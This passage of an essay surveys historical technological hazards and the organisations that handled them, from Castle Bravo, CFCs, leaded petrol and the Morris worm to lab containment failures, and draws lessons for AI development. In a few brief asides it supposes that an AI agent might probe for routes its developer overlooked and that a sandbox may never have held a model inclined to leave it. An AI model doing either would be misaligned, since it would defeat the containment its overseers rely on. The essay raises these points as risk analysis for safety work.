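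The high yield was also less of a surprise than is usually thought. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the scientists running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield and learned on 18 February that it could reach about 15 megatons. The task force used the upper limit to plan how to protect people, and the likely yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

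A mistake about fallout harmed the islanders. After the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many inferred that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. But Wellerstein points out that they had mapped the fallout only upwind of the explosion, while most of it had blown downwind over the open sea. The 5% figure was therefore low partly because they had not measured where most of the fallout landed.

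The planners did not fully trust this theory, and they kept a rule that high winds had to blow away from inhabited islands. They also added safety margins: they allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout where experience suggested six, counted smaller particles than before, and widened the angle over which the debris might spread. All these margins applied to quantities already in their model, in which the source of the fallout was a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. The model left out the main source, and larger margins would not have revealed the omission.

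In July 1953 a scientist named Plank reported that fallout might have come from the top of the Ivy Mike cloud. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground and would by then be scattered and much less radioactive, so they treated the possibility as of no practical importance.

The Bravo nuclear test threw about ten million tons of pulverised coral into the air. Within ten minutes the top of the cloud was 75 miles across and was dropping far coarser grains than the planners had expected at that height. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout began to reach the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

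Wellerstein and *The Bravo Accident* blame a change in the wind for the fallout on the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the high-altitude winds that mattered differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. They also argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, since a later 7-megaton test made a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test. But their account is in one respect more damaging to the planners than the wind explanation, because it attributes the fallout to a fault in their model rather than to bad luck.

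*The Bravo Accident* records that the task force moved its ships 50 miles further out to sea when the weather outlook worsened at midnight. Nobody moved the islanders until after the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 of them received too much radiation. *The Bravo Accident* counts 239 Marshallese who were significantly exposed, presumably because it covers fewer islands. It also counts 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen. One of the fishermen later died, although Wellerstein notes that people still dispute whether the fallout or his treatment killed him.

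The designers underestimated the yield, but they had worked out how high it could be. Los Alamos scientists had likewise examined whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested the first one. The fallout prediction was also wrong, and nobody had set a worst case for it by assuming that the whole cloud might come down.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks could poison people nearby. Around 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would do the same job without catching fire or poisoning anyone. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs passed every safety test that chemists of the time would have thought to run.

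They are safe to breathe largely because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing destroys them in the lower atmosphere, and they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine attacks ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light, in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
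2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the cycle. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it, so a small amount of CFC does a great deal of damage.

Nobody could have worked out in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the layer in 1930. In the late 1950s, James Lovelock invented the instrument that made it possible to measure traces of CFCs in the open air, and in the early 1970s he found the gases all over the Atlantic. He and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the presence of these gases "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about the ozone layer the following year.

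Their paper led the United States to ban CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and went on selling them for other uses. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. This ozone hole surprised even the scientists who had given the warning, because their models had predicted a slow loss over many decades. The models did not include reactions that take place on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

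The warning therefore came about 46 years after the invention, and the treaty followed 13 years later. A treaty could stop new emissions but not remove CFCs already in the air. One of the most common CFCs stays there for about 100 years on average, so about 61% of any release remains after 50 years (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). The 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

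Of the four cases, CFCs best support the view that some harms are impossible to foresee. Still, a chemist in 1930 could have asked where a gas goes if nothing breaks it down. No one could have answered, but the question would have been a good reason to keep measuring the air as production grew. Asking it required general knowledge about long-lasting chemicals, which is the kind of knowledge Genus and Stirling have in mind, and did not depend on any theory about ozone.

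### Leaded petrol

Midgley also developed leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned that lead in exhaust could be a serious danger to public health, and in early 1923 Midgley took time off to recover from lead poisoning.

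In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive for petrol had hallucinations and fits and died. Some cities banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales while the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, held a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also opposed leaded petrol.

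The conference referred the question to a committee, which had about seven months to study it. The committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of lead poisoning among those who had only handled or burned leaded petrol, and concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed that year.

Henderson had predicted a slow build-up of lead in the whole population, which the committee could not have detected by observing adult workers for a few months. Nor could it have detected the damage to children's brains that researchers established decades later. The committee warned that longer experience might give a different result and urged the government to continue the research. Congress did not pay for it, and scientists funded by the lead and car industries did most of the research for the next 40 years. Their leading figure, Robert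 Kehoe, held that the industry should keep selling the additive until someone proved it harmful.

Collingridge's dilemma does not describe this case, because in 1925 enough people knew enough to justify caution, and the additive would have been easy to control. A single company sold it, relatively few cars depended on it, and engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. The product worked and was very profitable for its manufacturers, which is close to what Merton meant by an immediate interest that crowds out consideration of other consequences. The manufacturers could act on that interest because the burden was on critics to prove harm rather than on the company to prove safety.

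In fairness to the committee, nearly all the known victims in 1925 had worked in factories, where better ventilation was a reasonable remedy, and Henderson had little direct evidence for his forecast. But once leaded gasoline was widely used, removing it took decades. The United States began to phase it out in the mid-1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, which gives some idea of how much of the exposure had been avoidable.

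### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, on the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show that computer security was weak, and he designed the worm to use little of a computer's processing time so that nobody would notice it.

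This required limiting the worm to one copy, or at most a few, on each computer. The worm therefore checked each computer it reached for an existing copy and moved on if the result was positive. Morris realised that administrators could protect their computers by faking a positive result, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got one.

He expected that computers would rarely get the question more than a few times. But the worm reached the same computers repeatedly, and every extra copy sent the question too. Suppose each copy reaches computers that already have the worm seven times an hour. Under the one-in-seven rule, it adds one copy an hour on average, so the total doubles every hour, and each original copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours (2^10). Under a one-in-700 rule, each original would become only about 1.1 (1.01^10). The real growth must have slowed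 as the computers became overloaded, but by then they were useless to their owners. A common estimate is that the worm affected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though nobody counted them properly.

Morris saw within hours that the worm was out of control. A friend at Harvard helped him send an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Collingridge's dilemma played out in a single night, because the spread that showed Morris the problem also kept him from correcting it in time.

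Morris could have learned of the flaw in his worm earlier. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto described leaving a small, harmless worm running overnight on their own network and finding computers crashed all over the building the next morning. They stopped it with a built-in emergency signal that told every copy to stop. Morris included no such signal, perhaps because anyone who discovered it could have used it against the worm. Even without reading their paper, he could have found the flaw by running the worm on a few isolated computers or doing a short calculation. His mistake was to add a rule to deal with one danger without checking what else the rule would do.

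### Remembered disasters and forgotten alarms

| Technology | First use | Relevant warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | 1954 | 1953, possible fallout from the top of an earlier cloud | Treaty of 1963 against tests in the atmosphere |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | Treaty of 1987 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide |
| Morris worm | 1988 | 1982, a similar worm had run out of control | Within days |

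In three of the four cases, somebody had described the danger, or something close to it, before the first use. But these cases are well known because they ended badly, and few people write histories of warnings that came to nothing, so the cases alone don't show that people should listen to warnings.

Studying only disasters can make warnings seem more reliable than they were. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies do serious harm, and that somebody warned about 15 of them. A historian of disasters would find that 75% had a warning. But suppose critics also warned about 200 of the harmless technologies. Someone who heard a warning at the time would then have been right to put the chance of serious harm at about 7% (15 out of 215). The historian could not work this out from the disasters alone, because they don't show how many false alarms there were.

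The European Environment Agency faced this problem with *Late lessons from early warnings*, its collection of cases in which governments acted too late. The first volume (2001) has 14 case studies, including one by Farman on CFCs and related chemicals. The second (2013) adds others, including leaded petrol. Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar who studies precaution, has criticised the agency for selecting cases of neglected danger and leaving out cases of needless regulation.

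In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner responded to the charge that precaution produces many false alarms. They drew on a literature search that had found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that governments had regulated a danger that was not real. On examination, only four proved to be false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight in the southern United States. In many of the others, the risk turned out to be real or scientists still disagreed about it.

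The study is useful against critics who recite lists of supposed false alarms, because most cases on those lists are evidently doubtful examples. It doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases came from published complaints, so they are not a fair sample of all warnings. The study also counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it, which leaves out baseless warnings that officials ignored. Cases in which scientists still disagreed about the danger did not count as false alarms either, although some of those dangers will probably prove imaginary. Four out of 88 is therefore better read as a minimum.

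Some warnings look like false alarms because people acted on them and prevented the harm. In the late 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their software stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. People still argue about how much of the work was necessary, because the repairs removed most of the evidence. Merton described such predictions, which prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome, as self-defeating. Because of them, a record of past warnings will make the people who gave them look worse than they were.

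Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. But a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. At the 7% chance in the invented example, a precaution that would reliably prevent the harm is worth taking if its downsides are less than about a fourteenth as bad as the harm. By that standard, moving the islanders before the Bravo test would have been easy to justify, even for planners who thought Plank was probably wrong.

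## Hazards foreseen in advance, and the record of physical containment

Physicists and biologists have several times recognised a possible danger before it hurt anyone. They then either calculated that the danger was not real or held back their own work until they knew more.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, while American physicists were still working out how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set fire to the air. In very hot air, two nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller raised this worry with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Bethe soon concluded that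 the air would not ignite.

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. A 1959 magazine article reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that such a probability had ever existed.

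Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusion would release energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

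Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature. By the report's figures, this would take the energy of more than 1,000 tonnes of fissile material, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would stop the reaction.

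The real margin was larger than the factor of 1.6 because the assumptions were exaggerated. The physicists were more concerned that they might have left out some more complicated way for the air to burn. They could not exclude this, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Like the fallout margins for Castle Bravo, the safety factor did not cover a process missing from the model. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory analysed the problem again and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

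### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the figure the argument produces. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

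A safety report provides only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Lowering the stated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

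Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The real rate of serious errors must be higher, because many never lead to a retraction. They also examined the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven. One of its main arguments needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

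The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth not having been destroyed by natural collisions in space. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing collider risks. Hardly any argument is reliable enough to justify such a low number.

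The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first.

| Support for a stated risk of 1 in a billion | Chance that all of it is flawed | Risk if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| One weaker argument | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |
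| Two arguments with a shared assumption that is wrong once in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

Physicists used this approach in 2008 to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

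The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that risk were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the second term would be negligible. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, and their paper may be an example. It attributes Castle Bravo's high yield to neglected lithium-7, an explanation that weapons scientists have since rejected, but the formula doesn't depend on that explanation and is still correct.

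If the argument is flawed, the risk is probably much higher for an AI system than it was for the atmosphere. An agent that cannot finish its task may try many routes until it finds one its developer overlooked, whereas air does not search for gaps in a physicist's argument. A developer's estimate that its barriers will rarely fail together must also account for the chance that its reasoning is flawed, because the barriers may share an unknown flaw.

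### Szilard and the chain reaction

A single wartime project could study on its own whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, foresaw a danger that he could limit only if his rivals cooperated. In London in 1933, he realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would grow explosively, though nobody yet knew of a nucleus that behaved this way.

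Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that parts of it were wrong. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, senior British physicists rejected both the secrecy and the science, and they were right about the reactions Szilard was then considering. Szilard expected many people to think it was too early to act until it was too late. Collingridge described a similar dilemma 45 years later.

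On 21 December 1938 Szilard asked the British navy to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he cancelled the request.

In New York, Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep work on uranium secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

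By March 1939 teams in New York and Paris had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Leading American and British scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused.

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had already gone to an American journal. Weart, who had access to both sides' papers, gives more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would honour a pact proposed by two refugees, and might have lost funding if others had published first. He had also seen an American press release that wrongly suggested the main result was already public. On 22 April 1939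 his team published an estimate that each split nucleus releases three to four neutrons, which prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. At Szilard's urging, the head of Fermi's department asked Fermi to withhold the result. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. That summer, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to let a committee of scientists review papers on uranium before publication. But in June, before this system was working, a journal printed a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium.

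The secrecy probably slowed Germany, but it's hard to know by how much, because the German programme was also far smaller than the American one. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, finds that the possibility of a terrible bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Few people thought hard about what it would mean. Szilard was unusual mainly because he tried to organise a response before there was any proof.

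### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could insert DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that modified bacteria, such as those carrying the genes of a tumour virus, might escape and spread among people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

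*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. For the most dangerous permitted work, laboratories needed airlocks, showers, and lower air pressure than outside, so that any leak would flow inwards. The conference advised against some experiments altogether.

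It also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This is a good example of defence in depth, because bacteria that escaped through a broken seal or a technician's carelessness would still die.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. Scientists then tested the fears directly. In one experiment, under the strictest containment, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

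MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) examined whether Asilomar shows, as people sometimes claim, that scientists can identify the dangers of a new technology and act in time. The scientists were right to be careful, given what they knew, but the danger they foresaw mostly did not exist. The episode is therefore better evidence that researchers can agree to pause, and later loosen their rules, than that they can predict harm. It does not show whether the containment would have held against a dangerous organism.

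### What made foresight possible

| Danger | How people could check it | Who had to cooperate | Time available | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Calculation from known physics | One project | About three years before the first test | Low, since theorists worked while others built the bomb |
| Secrecy about fission, 1939 | Measurement of neutrons | A few laboratories in several countries | Weeks | High, since a rival might publish first |
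| Secrecy about fission, 1940 | As above | American scientists and journal editors | Months | Lower, as publication mattered less in wartime |
| Recombinant DNA | Experiments on weakened bacteria and mice | A small research community that relied on public funding | Several years before industrial use | About seven months of postponed work for most experiments |

The 1939 agreement not to publish failed even though only two teams were doing the key measurement, because each had a strong reason to publish before the other. The biologists at Asilomar could only guess at the hazard, but their guess was good enough because they lost little by waiting and had time to correct it.

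Only the question about the atmosphere had a nearly decisive answer in advance. It concerned a few well-understood physical processes, and the physicists could assume the worst about each. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will try to do. In this respect, developers are more like the biologists, who had to contain the organisms while still learning how dangerous those organisms were.

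### The lunar quarantine

In the 1960s scientists feared that astronauts might bring back harmful microbes from the moon. NASA's engineers argued that material near the lunar surface was surely sterile. In September 1965 a representative of the US Public Health Service replied that an effective quarantine would be worth having even if it cost $50 million, according to a history by the National Academies.

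NASA built a laboratory in Houston to isolate the astronauts for three weeks, along with their samples and equipment. Staff were to handle the moon rocks inside sealed cabinets, through built-in gloves, and to sterilise waste with steam in autoclaves. They also exposed animals and plants to lunar dust to see whether any fell ill.

The Apollo 11 quarantine, meant to contain any lunar microbes, failed before the crew reached the laboratory in July 1969. IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* recounts that the capsule released cabin air during its descent and that the crew opened the hatch at sea. NASA could have lifted the capsule onto the ship with the crew still inside, but considered this too risky for them, giving more weight to a familiar danger to three people than to a very unlikely danger to everyone else.

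Scoles's *Cosmic luck* reports that cabinets and autoclaves leaked inside the laboratory, and that 24 workers came into contact with lunar material. One accident began when an astronaut dropped a film magazine on the moon. CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* reports that a technician and four other workers were exposed to the dust on it and then joined the quarantine.

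Staff knew about many of these failures at the time, but NASA had assured the public that its safeguards were impermeable. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) documented the breaches more fully 54 years later. The breaches harmed nobody because the moon has no microbes. Degroot judged that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". An AI sandbox could likewise look successful only because it has never held a model inclined to leave it.

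### Smallpox in Birmingham

Doctors had understood for centuries how dangerous and contagious smallpox was. In the summer of 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) was close to declaring it extinct in nature, but a few laboratories still kept the virus, including one at the University of Birmingham's medical school. Staff there were supposed to be vaccinated and to handle the virus in a safety cabinet inside a restricted room.

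Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above, fell ill on 11 August. Doctors did not recognise smallpox until 24 August, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, took his own life during the outbreak. Health officials traced and vaccinated several hundred people, which probably prevented a wider epidemic.

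Parker's virus matched a strain that the laboratory had been handling in late July. Official investigators thought the virus had most likely travelled through an air duct to a room she used, but a court later found the evidence for this too weak and acquitted the university. The route remains unknown. The investigators also found that the laboratory had no airlock or showers and that staff sometimes worked with the virus outside the cabinet.

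There had been ample warning. In 1966 another photographer at the same medical school caught a mild form of smallpox, which spread to other people. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people, which led the government to set up a group to oversee such work. That group inspected the Birmingham laboratory and let it continue. WHO inspectors told Bedson that his facilities fell short of their standards, but asked for only minor changes. The laboratory was due to close at the end of 1978, and Bedson was hurrying to finish his research. He had told WHO that the work was decreasing when it had increased.

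### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had an even stronger reason to contain the anthrax at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, because workers there were drying it into a powder for use as a weapon. Filters on the exhaust pipes were supposed to catch spores before the air left the building.

In early April 1979 the plant released anthrax over the city. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but nobody recorded this in the official logbook. The next shift started the machines without replacing the filter. Alibek was not at the plant, so his account is second-hand, but if it is right, one missing logbook entry was enough to make containment fail.

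At least 66 people died. Local pathologists identified anthrax within about ten days, but officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated medical records. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, at first found the official story plausible. In the early 1990s he led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction on 2 April. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had by then admitted the military was responsible.

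The people running the laboratories in Birmingham and Sverdlovsk knew that their organisms could kill, so better forecasting would have added little. They lacked a reliable way to notice that a barrier had failed. Doctors discovered both escapes through patients who had fallen ill, about a month after the probable exposure in Birmingham and more than a week after the release in Sverdlovsk. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, when Hugging Face noticed the intruders first. But an AI developer has an advantage over those laboratories because it can record nearly everything an agent does and check the record while the agent is running.

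## Studies of organisations that handle dangerous technology

A complete record of what an agent did is useful only if somebody reads and understands it. Organisations often fail at this. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents in Britain over an 11-year period. He found that warning signs had often built up for years before a disaster without anyone acting on them.

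### Warnings that nobody connects

One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966. The slide killed 144 people, most of them children. Waste heaps there had slid before, and three years earlier the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Barry Turner called the time before a disaster the incubation period. An organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate, but people miss them or explain them away until something, often a minor mistake, triggers the disaster. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists the reasons he gave for why people fail to act on these events. They may hold wrong assumptions, dismiss complaints from outsiders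 or concentrate on a visible problem that hides a bigger one. The information may be scattered, or the safety rules so out of date that nobody remarks on breaches. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

Turner thought that any organisation would have some of this blindness, because people can work together only if they agree to neglect the same things. If every team in a company weighed every risk, the company would get very little done.

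The signals that OpenAI failed to act on in May and June 2026 closely fit Turner's account. But Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who also studied accidents, pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed. Managers can therefore use Turner's cases, like other collections of disasters, to learn where to look for signals, but not to judge how worried to be about the ones they find.

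### Warnings that people learn to accept

NASA's engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.

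On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching in freezing weather the next morning, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

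The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people depart from their own safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found a gradual slide into a disastrous mistake, without misconduct. Her later chapter *System Effects* adds that many of the shuttle's parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so the eroded O-rings did not stand out as a danger signal.

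The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the risk per flight was as low as 1 in 100,000, the figure some NASA managers gave. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, the second in 2003 after NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank. If the risk was 2 in 135 per flight, a run of 24 safe flights still had about a 70% chance of happening ((133/135)²⁴ ≈ 0.70).

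### Accidents built into the design

Perrow thought some accidents would happen however carefully people behaved. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by their interactions and coupling. Interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Coupling is tight if "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in Maas 2018, *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*), so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a cancelled lecture can be given the following week.

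Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a control-room light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow considered accidents inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, though they might be rare. He argued that small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread too fast to stop. Extra safety devices don't prevent this, because they add more parts that can interact. Reorganising the staff doesn't help either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan immediately. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

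*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) showed that Perrow's classification predicts accidents badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet they have few accidents, while mining and many factories have a lot. The paper objected that he had treated all systems in an industry as if they shared one design. Engineers can often choose looser coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. Designers can also remove a hazard instead of adding another safeguard.

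Even Three Mile Island may not have been a normal accident. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company that supplied both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but their warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. This looks more like Turner's incubation than an unforeseeable coincidence. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) notes that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins rejected Perrow's reading of the accident. Perrow himself later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and social causes.

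### Organisations that rarely fail

If Perrow was right, some organisations should have had far more accidents than they did. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn why these organisations had fewer. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added a nuclear power plant. Three senior researchers spent five to ten days at a time on the carriers over three years, watching the work from different parts of the ship.

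The researchers found that several people checked the same task. For instance, at least three controlled the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft. Staff trained constantly and doubted that their existing procedures would ever be enough. In an emergency, decisions passed to the people who knew most about the problem, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma about organisation was that people can safely make decisions on the spot if they share the same goals and training.

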